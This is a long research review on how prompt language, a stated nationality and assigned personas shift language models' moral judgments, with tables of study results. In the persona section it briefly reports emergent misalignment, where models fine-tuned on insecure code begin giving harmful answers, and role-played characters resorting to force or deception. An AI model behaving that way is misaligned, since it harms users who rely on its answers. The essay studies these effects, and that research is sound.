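The model's priorities can also change in individual cases in ways the averages don't show. In one Reddit post, a woman has taken in her sister and brother-in-law, who lost their apartment to their child's medical debts, and she asks them to stop showering together. In English, the model judged against her for imposing a needless rule on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it sided with her because homeowners may set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". In one of the Chinese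 cases, the administrator of an online forum deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The model called this censorship in its English explanation and keeping order in its Chinese one.

Li and colleagues chose these examples because the ratings changed so much, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are. They describe the examples as a reweighting of moral concerns, which is in tension with their conclusion that priorities stay stable. The mention of Chinese family culture also suggests that the model treated the family as Chinese. If so, the assumed facts may have changed along with the priorities.

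### The persona, the length and the language pair

The instruction to think as a native Chinese speaker also assigns a persona, and a persona can change a model's moral ratings by itself.

Ernie's results suggest that the instruction to reason in a particular language can affect verdicts even when the model doesn't follow it. When Ernie received the Chinese cases in Chinese, it always reasoned in Chinese, even when instructed to reason in English. It still gave 43.6% harsh verdicts under the English instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one. If those rates are correct, a difference in reasoning language can't explain the 12-point gap.

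Li and colleagues checked whether their result was due to models that often failed to reason in the language they were told to use. Six models reasoned in English about Chinese stories more than 90% of the time when told to. For these models, the reasoning effect was 5.17 points and the question effect was 3.54. For the three less compliant models, the figures were 10.71 and 3.13. Among the compliant models, the reasoning language still matters more than the question language, but by much less than the headline ratio of two to one.

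Their direct test of the persona explanation, which replaced the persona with an instruction to keep the same moral standards as in English, covered 30 stories and three models. These are the shares of verdicts that differed from the ones the same model gave under a standard English prompt:

| | With the persona | With the instruction to keep the same standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 50.0% | 36.7% |
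| Qwen3 235B | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the flips remained, which suggests that the persona isn't the whole explanation. But the test is so small that the percentages for Qwen and Claude each correspond to a difference of one story. Li and colleagues also point out that changing the question language flips many of Ernie's verdicts even when it reasons in Chinese throughout. That is good evidence that the question language affects verdicts, but it doesn't show that the effect of the reasoning language is independent of the persona.

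The length of the reasoning may also be a cause. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and Li and colleagues report that lenient verdicts tend to come with shorter explanations. A model that deliberates less might find fewer reasons to condemn somebody. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) provides some evidence that the amount of reasoning can matter. It found that models put more emphasis on self-interest and on security and tradition when they reasoned in writing before answering than when they answered directly.

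But a character count is a poor way to compare English with Chinese, because a faithful Chinese translation of an English text typically has only a quarter to a third as many characters. Most of the difference in length could therefore come from the writing system. Researchers could settle this by comparing Chinese and English reasoning with the same number of distinct steps, or by asking for verdicts with no reasoning. Li and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

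Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar English and Chinese reasoning, 14.5% of the verdicts still flipped, compared with 19.3% overall. Differences in the reasoning seem to explain some of the flips, but many happened even when a model wrote much the same thing in both languages.

The study covers only one pair of languages, so it can't show whether the leniency is specific to reasoning in Chinese or would also appear with Arabic or Spanish.

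### The foreign-language effect in people

Psychologists have asked a similar question about bilingual people. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave 725 students the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man to his death in front of a trolley would save five others. Of those who read it in their native language, 18% said they would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. In a less emotional version, where pulling a switch diverts the trolley toward one man, about 80% chose to save the five in either language.

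To test whether a language's culture or its foreignness mattered, Costa, Foucart and colleagues compared native English speakers with native Spanish speakers. English speakers were more willing to push the man in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), while Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%). Both groups were more willing in their foreign language, so the difference came from foreignness rather than culture. The researchers think a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing somebody.

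Other researchers doubt this explanation. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that using a foreign language weakened emotions in both the footbridge and the switch dilemma but changed verdicts only in the first. They suggest that a foreign language makes it harder to recall social and moral norms. Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues that people using a foreign language have less spare mental capacity and fewer words for their reasons, so they resort to counting outcomes.

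The effect has turned out to be smaller and less reliable than the 2014 results suggested. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge. For everyday moral judgments, the kind closest to the Reddit posts, it was 0.12 and not statistically reliable. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reported inconsistent results from two preregistered studies, whose methods were fixed in advance. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reported two more preregistered studies and found no effect on decisions. In one of them, however, people using a foreign language took longer to decide, felt less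 sure and changed their minds more often.

Li and colleagues suggest that models may be showing a human-like language effect. A 7-point shift in a rate of about 40% is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, which is close to the estimate for everyday judgments in people. But unfamiliarity with the language is probably not the cause. If it were, we would expect models from Chinese developers to shift less than the others when working in Chinese, or in the opposite direction. On the Chinese cases, however, all five of these models gave fewer harsh verdicts with everything in Chinese than with everything in English, and so did seven of the other eight. This comparison is less clean than the one between English and Spanish speakers, because Chinese developers also train their models on a great deal of English.

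### Making a model reason in the user's language

People can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it, which is a good reason for models to reason in the user's language. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, tested whether this makes the answers worse. They adapted long dilemmas to the cultures of English, Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi and Malay speakers. The model judged whether a particular character would find an action acceptable. The character's stated values determined the correct answer, which could be yes, no or ambiguous.

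Lee and colleagues controlled the reasoning language without assigning a persona. They began the model's reasoning with a word in the chosen language, such as "Primero" for Spanish, and let the model continue. The same technique could improve the English–Chinese experiment by separating language from persona.

When Lee and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, its average score fell by 2.17 points out of 100. By default, the model rarely reasoned in the user's language, except in Chinese, and it was less accurate when they forced it to. Some of the verdicts that change with the reasoning language may therefore come from worse reasoning rather than a different moral standard. Li and colleagues' cases have no correct answer to score against, so their data can't show how much of the shift is due to errors. Most of their models are also much larger than Qwen3-4B and may lose less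 accuracy.

Training removed the average loss. Lee and colleagues had the model reason through invented dilemmas in all six languages, kept the attempts that reached the correct answer, and trained it on those. The trained model mostly reasoned in the user's language without being forced to. With the opening words added, it scored 2.02 points higher than the original model had when choosing its own reasoning language. Some of this gain may have come from the prompt, which now also told the model to select relevant ethical theories and principles before reasoning. The gain didn't extend to Hindi or Chinese, where the original model still scored highest when it chose its own reasoning language.

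## Stating a country or culture in the question

A person who asks for advice in Hindi gives the model a strong hint about their country. If the answer differs from the English one, the model may be responding to the language itself, or it may have inferred that the user is Indian and adjusted its answer. In the second case, an English message that mentioned India might have had the same effect. Language and country don't always go together, since many Nigerians, for example, write in English.

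Some studies deliberately vary language and country together. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, turned the Moral Machine's dilemmas into cases where a robot must decide whom to help first. They paired each country with one language, such as Japan with Japanese and Mexico with Spanish, because a robot working in a country would encounter both. The models' choices tracked national preferences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese, but the design can't separate the effect of language from that of country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) varied the country but used only English prompts. Naming a country was enough to reproduce meaningful cultural differences in five models' survey answers, though the paper cautions that the results might depend on the use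 of English.

### Four versions of each dilemma

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied language and country separately. The study used ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the user's family is already planning the user's marriage to an educated, respected person for whom the user feels nothing. In another, the eldest child of aging parents has a career-changing opportunity abroad. The study gave the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English or in a country's own language, with or without a statement such as "I am from India." The ten countries included Nigeria, India, Germany and the United States.

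Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). These are the average scores:

| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Stating the country lowered the score by 0.52 points in English and by 0.20 in the local language. Switching from English to the local language lowered it by 0.29 when no country was stated, but changed it by only 0.03 when one was. A plausible explanation is that the language is partly a clue to the country, and adds little once the user has named the country.

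The average change was only 0.03 because the models moved in opposite directions. When the question stated the country, using the local language moved Claude 0.144 points toward collectivist advice and Gemini 0.139 points toward individualist advice. GPT-5.4 also moved toward individualist advice, by 0.094 points, but this shift was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds to the country and ignores the language, but GPT-5.4's shift was two-thirds the size of Gemini's, so the data hardly distinguish the two models. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini. Correcting for three tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0167, which would make Claude's result borderline and Gemini's not significant.

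Stating a country in an English question had a larger effect than changing the language with no country stated, but the estimate is imprecise. The country effect was 1.21 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with language effects of 0.75, 0.32 and 0.39. All these figures depend on the same English baseline, which has only ten answers per model, filed under the United States. For Claude, the 95% interval for the country effect includes zero.

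The scoring adds more uncertainty. The two scoring models' ratings correlated at only 0.575, so each set explains about a third of the variation in the other. The models' instructions also named the user's country, and a scoring model might rate the same advice as more collectivist when told the user is Indian.

Nigeria provides a check on this because its local language in the study is English. The version with no stated country was therefore identical to the American baseline, except that the scoring instructions named Nigeria. Its average score was 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the dilemma lowered the average to about 3.8. At least in this case, stating the country in the dilemma changed the advice much more than naming it in the instructions changed the scoring.

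The study has no similar check for language. It doesn't describe translating the answers before scoring, so the scoring models presumably read some in Hindi or Korean and others in English. If they rated the same advice differently in different languages, this could produce a shift of 0.14 points. Such a bias would probably push all three models' scores the same way, so it would not easily explain why Claude's and Gemini's moved apart. But it could make one model's scores appear to shift when its advice hadn't changed.

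Like Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations, this one did not measure verdicts directly, so a half-point shift might not change a model's advice on the marriage.

### Nationality in value surveys

Stating a country in the question can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to what people in that country think. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested both effects with 63 survey questions in 11 languages, on ten models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some prompts asked for an answer "from the perspective of" a person of a given nationality, while others asked only for a human perspective.

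Changing the language and changing the nationality altered the answers by similar amounts, but only changing the nationality brought them much closer to people's answers. The average correlations in the table measure how well the models' answers followed the differences between countries. The two sets of questions came from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which measures six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

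| | Hofstede's module | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no nationality | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language and nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English and nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Writing the prompt in the local language as well as stating the nationality made the match worse. This is surprising for the World Values Survey, because the local-language prompts were based on the survey's official translations and so were closer to what people had read. However, the translations do differ in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the German version of a question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal relationship.

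Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found no such advantage for nationality. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models a moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts are justifiable. The questions were in English or Chinese, and the system prompt described the model as Chinese, as American, or as neither. After putting everyone's ratings on a common scale with an average of zero, they compared each model's ratings, a, with each person's, b:

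similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ² )

The result is 1 if two respondents have the same pattern of ratings and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. On the World Values Survey questions, the average was 0.43. It was 0.042 higher when the prompt's language matched the person's country, and 0.038 higher when the stated nationality matched it. On the other questionnaire, the increases were 0.017 and 0.014, respectively.

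These effects are small compared with the models' general leaning toward American answers. Even when Haslett and colleagues used each group's own language and stated no nationality, the models' similarity to Americans on the World Values Survey was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. All 20 models, including those made in China, leaned toward the Americans.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Haslett and colleagues compared models with individuals, who often differ from their compatriots, which limits how much any prompt can raise the similarity. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared models with national averages. Neither study tested quite what Jeripity Venkata did, because "You are a Chinese national" gives the model an identity, whereas "I am from China" describes the user.

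In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) studied JEV, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, so researchers don't have to interpret replies or deal with refusals. They asked it Hofstede's 24 survey questions in English and Arabic, describing the respondent as Saudi or American in 12 matched pairs that varied in age and gender, and also with no description. With eight ways of formatting the request and 30 repetitions, this produced 288,000 answers. The repetitions were almost identical, so chance explains very little of the variation.

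To see whether JEV treated the two nationalities realistically, Asseri and Asseri compared two sets of differences across Hofstede's six dimensions. One, **h**, was the published difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States. The other, **d**, was the difference between JEV's answers for Saudi and American respondents. They calculated how far **d** went in the direction of **h**, and how far it ended up from **h** overall:

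share covered = (**d** · **h**) / |**h**|²

discrepancy = |**d** − **h**| / |**h**|

In English, JEV covered 87% of the published difference but had a discrepancy of 62%. Coverage measures only how far JEV's difference extends in the direction of the published one, while discrepancy measures the total distance between the two, including errors in other directions. One of JEV's largest errors was on long-term orientation, where the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one. JEV's Saudi score was 33 points lower, partly because its Saudi respondents expressed much more national pride.

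In Arabic, the share fell to 62%, while the discrepancy was about the same, at 60%. To find out why, Asseri and Asseri put the description of the respondent in one language and the survey question in the other, using a different request format. These are the shares covered:

| | English question | Arabic question |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic description | 97.2% | 70.2% |

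The language of the question mattered far more than the language of the description. For example, on whether employees should never break an organization's rules, Saudi respondents scored about half a point higher than Americans on a five-point agreement scale when asked in English, but hardly higher when asked in Arabic. The study used only one Arabic translation, so it can't show whether this effect comes from Arabic in general or from the wording of those questions.

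Asking in Arabic was also not a substitute for stating Saudi nationality. With no respondent described, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV in the expected direction on only one of the six dimensions in the main request format, and on three or four in the others. The published scores are a rough benchmark because they come from different periods and unmatched groups of people.

### Asking for a native speaker

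A researcher who wants to know how a model advises Korean speakers could translate the questions into Korean, but it would be easier to ask in English and tell the model to answer as a native Korean speaker. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether the two methods give the same results. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English advice forum and gave them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, in English and 12 other languages.

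The models wrote advice and, in a separate task, chose one of three kinds of action. They could recommend confronting the problem directly, redirecting it (for example, through compromise or mediation), or disengaging. These are the percentages for each choice:

| | Confront | Redirect | Disengage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 34.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 |
| English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3 | 53.4 | 14.3 |
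| In the other language | 28.8 | 57.6 | 13.5 |

Working in the other language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while the native-speaker instruction reduced it by only 1.8. The instruction increased redirection by a quarter as much as working in the other language did. Languages with more confrontation under one method tended to have more under the other, so the instruction captured some of the differences among languages. These are net shifts, so they don't show how many individual recommendations changed.

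One user asked about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to" when criticized. Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 chose redirection and suggested telling him the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Answering in English as a native Korean speaker, it chose confrontation and suggested asking him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. Across the study, the native-speaker answers used warmer words but gave less concrete help with planning.

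The questions in other languages were machine translations, which could have caused some of the difference. Won and Hu repeated the analysis using only the translations that came closest to the original when translated back into English. In most languages, the native-speaker instruction still led to more confrontation than working in the language did, and the direction of the difference stayed the same in all 12. Two other wordings of the instruction, tested on a smaller sample, gave the same overall result. The study has no answers from real speakers of Korean or any of the other languages, so it can't show which method represents them better.

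These results are also relevant to the English–Chinese experiment, in which Li and colleagues told models to think as native Chinese speakers. If such an instruction has only a modest effect in English, the persona is less likely to explain the whole effect of reasoning in Chinese. This evidence is only indirect because the tasks differed.

### What a stated country could mean to a model

A model can treat "I am from India" as a fact about the user's circumstances. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, the user is considering reporting a relative to the authorities, and a sensible answer depends on what the authorities are likely to do. In another, it depends on whether objecting to a manager's decision could end a career. A model that recommends more caution where the risks are greater may be applying the same moral standard to different facts. But the user's statement is weak evidence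 of those facts, because someone from India may live in Toronto.

The model could also take a stated country as a request for local norms. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté explicitly asked for a national perspective, so they wanted the model's answers to match that country's survey answers more closely. A user who mentions a country may want something else. In another dilemma, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career. She already knows what the people around her think, and may be asking a chatbot because she hopes for a different view.

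Naming a country may instead prompt the model to produce a stereotype. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it mentioned leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". Stereotypes are harder to spot in ordinary advice because they don't sound absurd there.

Compared with a benchmark made from World Values Survey data, the models' advice to users was 0.76 points too individualist on average across all the countries, but 0.43 points too collectivist for Japan. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented, while Japanese people's own answers have become more individualist.

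The benchmark has serious problems, however. It gives Japan the maximum score of 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice on those four could only match the benchmark or look too collectivist. It also seems to use the wrong survey questions. It takes attitudes to divorce from question 45, which is about greater respect for authority. Divorce is question 185 in the list that Haslett and colleagues used from the same wave of the survey.

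Other data better support the stereotype explanation. On the 23 World Values Survey questions that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used to compare countries, Japanese people's answers were similar to those of Germans, Dutch people and Americans. Chinese people's answers did not closely match those from any other country in the study. Yet in Jeripity Venkata's English prompts, "I am from Japan" and "I am from China" each lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.50, while "I am from Germany" raised it to 4.40. The models treated Japanese users like Chinese users, although Japanese people's survey answers were closer to those of Germans. The models may still have been adjusting to real circumstances, since openly contradicting a manager may carry similar risks in Japan and China.

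Researchers could separate the three readings by adding detail to the dilemmas. If a prompt already describes the relevant laws, the user's income and how the relatives are likely to react, the country should matter less to a model that was using it to infer those facts. The prompt could also specify whether the user wants to know what is acceptable locally or what the model itself would advise. If the stated country still changed the answer, the most likely explanations would be a stereotype or a different moral standard for people from that country.

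## Assigning the model a persona

Some of the value surveys told a model that it was Chinese or American, which gave it a persona with a single trait. Developers often assign much more detailed personas. A company might have its chatbot answer as a strict fitness coach or a kindly grandmother, and users may ask it whether they have treated a friend badly. The verdict may depend on the persona, and it may also change when the user asks the same question again.

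### Measuring steadiness and change

Costa and colleagues (first posted November 2025, since revised) measure these two kinds of variation separately. Moral robustness is how steady a model's ratings are when the same persona answers the same question repeatedly, and moral susceptibility is how much the ratings differ between personas.

Suppose P personas each answer Q questions several times. Let μ_pq be the average rating that persona p gives on question q, and σ_pq the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. The two measures are:

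robustness: R = 1 / σ̄, where σ̄ = (1 / PQ) Σ_p Σ_q σ_pq

susceptibility: S = (1 / Q) Σ_q τ_q, where τ_q = √( (1 / P) Σ_p (μ_pq − μ̄_q)² )

Here μ̄_q is the average of all the personas' means on question q. Robustness is the inverse of the typical spread within a persona, and susceptibility is the typical spread between personas.

For example, suppose a model plays a headmaster and a street musician. As each of them, it rates the statement "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" four times, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

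| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headmaster | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 4.5 | 0.58 |
| Musician | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average standard deviation is 0.29, so robustness is 1 / 0.29, or about 3.5. The two means are each 1.25 points from their average of 3.25, so susceptibility is 1.25. If the headmaster had answered 5 every time, robustness would be infinite, but susceptibility would rise only to 1.5.

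### Results for 15 models

Costa and colleagues ran their test, with 30 questions, 100 personas and ten repetitions at a temperature of 0.1, on 15 models from six developers. These are the scores of ten of the models:

| | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
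| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

The most robust model scored about 33 times as high as the least robust, and models from the same developer tended to have similar scores. A model would score about 108 if it gave the same rating all ten times for 97% of the combinations of persona and question, and if one of its ten ratings differed from the rest by one point for the other 3%. It would score about 3.3 if one rating in ten differed by a point for nearly every combination.

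Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04 on the questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale, and had almost no correlation with robustness (−0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than 30 times as robust as Grok 4, but the two models' answers changed by about the same amount from one character to another. A robust model can therefore answer a repeated question consistently as one character and still express different moral views as another.

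The 33-fold gap also depends on the low temperature. Suppose two models each split their probability between two neighboring ratings, and the leading rating's raw score is ahead by 0.3 points in one model and 0.6 in the other. The model with the bigger lead is about four times as robust at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 3% more robust at a temperature of 1. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the robustness scores of five OpenAI models also moved closer together as the temperature rose. At the temperatures people normally use, the differences between developers are probably much smaller. The test also can't be repeated in this form on models with a fixed temperature, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

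Most of the persona descriptions have little to do with morality, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan flora and an iOS developer who loathes excessive typecasting. The models still gave these characters different moral outlooks. On average across the models, a traditionalist who thinks people should celebrate Christmas only in December scored 4.58 on authority and 4.40 on purity, compared with 2.55 and 1.95 when the models had no persona. A skeptical statistician scored 1.64 and 1.02. Personas with explicit moral views might differ even more, so the susceptibility scores may understate how far a persona can move a model.

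### Whether training explains the two measures

Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness depends mainly on post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant, because robustness varies with the developer and not with the model's size. They suggest that susceptibility depends mainly on pre-training, the earlier stage of learning to predict text, because susceptibility varies little between models that have all learned from similar text.

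These inferences rest on comparisons between finished models. The developer accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), which is strong evidence that something about the developer matters. But models from the same developer usually share pre-training data and design as well as post-training methods, so these comparisons don't show which stage is responsible.

The evidence that susceptibility depends on the developer is weaker. The developer accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which is not statistically significant. Dividing the 15 models into six groups at random would already account for about 36%, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between developers. Similar post-training could also explain similar susceptibility, since every developer trains its models to follow instructions, including instructions to play a role.

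In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) further trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on examples of insecure code. Such training is known to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. As a control, they trained other copies on secure code. All the copies then answered the moral questionnaire as the same 100 personas.

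Robustness fell by 66% to 88% after training on insecure code, and by an average of 60% after training on secure code. This supports the idea that post-training can determine robustness. It also shows that robustness is fragile, because the secure code had nothing to do with morality or role-play.

The results are less favorable to the idea that pre-training fixes susceptibility. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 37% to 112%, while the most susceptible of the original 15 models scored only 57% higher than the least. Further training can therefore change one model's susceptibility by more than the entire gap between those models. But training on insecure code is unusual. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models more gently on bad medical, financial and sports advice, susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16%, so ordinary post-training might leave it mostly unchanged.

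A more direct test would measure the same model before and after its developer's own post-training. This would be difficult because models that have only had pre-training don't reliably follow an instruction to play a character, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

The experiment also shows that high susceptibility doesn't necessarily mean richer characters. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code, and in 73% afterward. The characters moved further apart partly because the model gave fewer intermediate ratings. Costa and Vicente think the training damaged the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct.

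### Political personas on the Moral Machine

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested how three models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) choose between particular victims. They generated 10,000 dilemmas and assigned opposing pairs of personas, such as a man and a woman, or a conservative and a progressive. For each persona, they calculated nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. To get the distance between two personas, they squared the differences between their preferences, added them up and took the square root, as Jin and colleagues did when comparing models with people.

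GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. A gap of 0.16 on each of the nine preferences would produce this distance, as would a gap of 0.48 on just one. The personas differed markedly on social status, with the conservative persona tending to save people of higher status and the progressive persona those of lower status.

Real conservatives and progressives who had played the Moral Machine differed much less. The largest differences between human groups were by age and gender, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate political divisions.

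Part of the contrast may come from how the comparison was set up. Many players placed themselves near the middle of the political scale, while the prompt told the model only that it was "a conservative person" or "a progressive person". A model given a single trait for a character may rely heavily on it. Still, the personas were not accurate. GPT-4o playing a progressive was 1.16 away from real progressives, while GPT-4o with no persona was 0.85 away from players in general.

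The Llama 2 results are much less reliable. Without a persona, Llama 2 chose one of the two options in 93% of the dilemmas. It did so in 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so its preferences in these roles come from a small and possibly unusual set of answers.

### Who gets the blame

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B on 131 disputes from "Am I the Asshole" posts, with 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Human annotators had split evenly on each dispute between blaming the poster and blaming the other people involved. The models rated each dispute from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame), so 3 matches the divided human verdict.

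GPT-4o's average rating was 2.86 with no persona and lower with every group of personas, which means that adding a persona made it blame the author more. Personas had the opposite effect on Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Adding a persona therefore does not consistently make models harsher or more lenient toward the author.

Politics and personality affected the ratings most. Personas from the libertarian left blamed the author least, and those from the authoritarian right the most. But adding a persona had little effect overall. In a sample of 100 personas, GPT-4o's average was 2.72, which was 0.14 points below its average without a persona. Reversing the order of the two options lowered the 2.72 average by about the same amount, to 2.59. The same reversal raised Llama 4 Maverick's average from 2.71 to 3.05, from slight blame for the author to roughly neutral.

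Changing whose side the model was on had a much larger effect. GPT-4o's average rose to 3.30 when it had to imagine being the author and fell to 1.82 when it had to imagine being the author's opponent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes to a story but highly sensitive to its point of view. A role in the dispute seems to matter more than the age, politics or personality of an outside observer.

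Xiao and colleagues used the same 131 disputes with 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, including hobbies, medical history and criminal record. They tested eight models, most of them fairly small open-weight ones. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Four labels assigned at random would explain about 0.26% in a sample this size, so ideology had hardly any detectable effect for most of the models.

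This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from 2025. Liu and colleagues found statistically significant differences between political groups, but even small differences can be significant in a large sample. A political label may also have less influence when it is one of 26 attributes, whereas Kim and colleagues gave the model only one attribute. Deployed characters usually have more than one trait, so the political gap of 0.48 is probably a poor guide to how they behave.

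Even without a political effect, a model's verdicts could still differ from one character to another. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, spread its ratings over almost the whole scale. There appears to be only one rating per persona and dispute, however, so it's impossible to tell whether these differences came from the characters or from chance. Separate measures of robustness and susceptibility solve this problem.

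### What a persona changes in newer models

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They stopped 40 short stories and drama scripts partway through and had the models play the characters from there. Whenever a character faced a choice with consequences, they also gave the situation to the same model with the character's personality, relationships and goals removed, leaving the name, location and factual memories.

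Another model classified the actions by how assertively the character acted: yielding, holding firm, pressing on, openly opposing someone, or resorting to means such as force, theft or deception. It also judged which levels suited the persona.

The characters acted within the range that suited them 80% to 86% of the time, but in about three quarters of cases, the action the model chose without the persona was already within that range. The high rate is therefore not strong evidence that the persona controls the model's choices. The persona moved the action to a different, suitable level only 7% of the time for Gemini and 16% to 18% of the time for the other models.

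These figures are only a rough measure of the persona's influence. Two quite different actions can count as equally forceful, so the test misses some of the changes that a persona causes. But the study ran each choice only once without the persona, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance. It measured what characters did, not whether they thought an act was right.

When a persona conflicted with the model's usual behavior, the usual behavior was more often the cautious one. If a persona called for crossing a line, five of the models had the character do so 79% to 87% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 64% of the time. A persona may therefore affect serious choices less than its questionnaire answers suggest.

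### Portraying a verdict and giving one

The main objection to treating these results as changes of moral view is that a model playing a character gives the character's verdicts rather than its own. Costa and colleagues' prompt begins by telling the model that it is role-playing. If the model then gives a traditionalist and a statistician the same views on authority, it has done the task badly. On this view, high susceptibility can be a sign of skill at role-play.

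Liu and colleagues' prompt is more ambiguous. It instructs the model to judge the dispute as an impartial outsider but also to reflect every aspect of the persona, including social class and political ideology. A model can't fully do both. If a model given an authoritarian persona blames the author more, it may be portraying a biased judge or trying to judge impartially from a different starting point.

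Models can distinguish what is right from what a person would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models cases in which somebody witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative, and asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. When the criminal was a burglar and the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty stops people from doing it.

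The models nearly always judged that reporting was right, however close the witness was to the criminal. Their predictions of what people would do depended much more on the relationship. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their moral verdicts, though these answers are hard to interpret because a chatbot doesn't witness burglaries. Asking a model to predict a person's behavior can therefore produce a different answer from asking for its moral verdict, and a question put to a persona may be partly a request for such a prediction.

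However, a model can report a character's values correctly and still act on its usual ones. Zhang and colleagues interviewed their characters during the stories and found that the models remembered their assigned personas. One character, Isolde Varne, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and confirmed this in every interview. Yet when her persona called for a forceful act, she backed down, just as the model did without the persona. In general, the characters who described themselves most accurately were not the ones whose personas most changed their choices.

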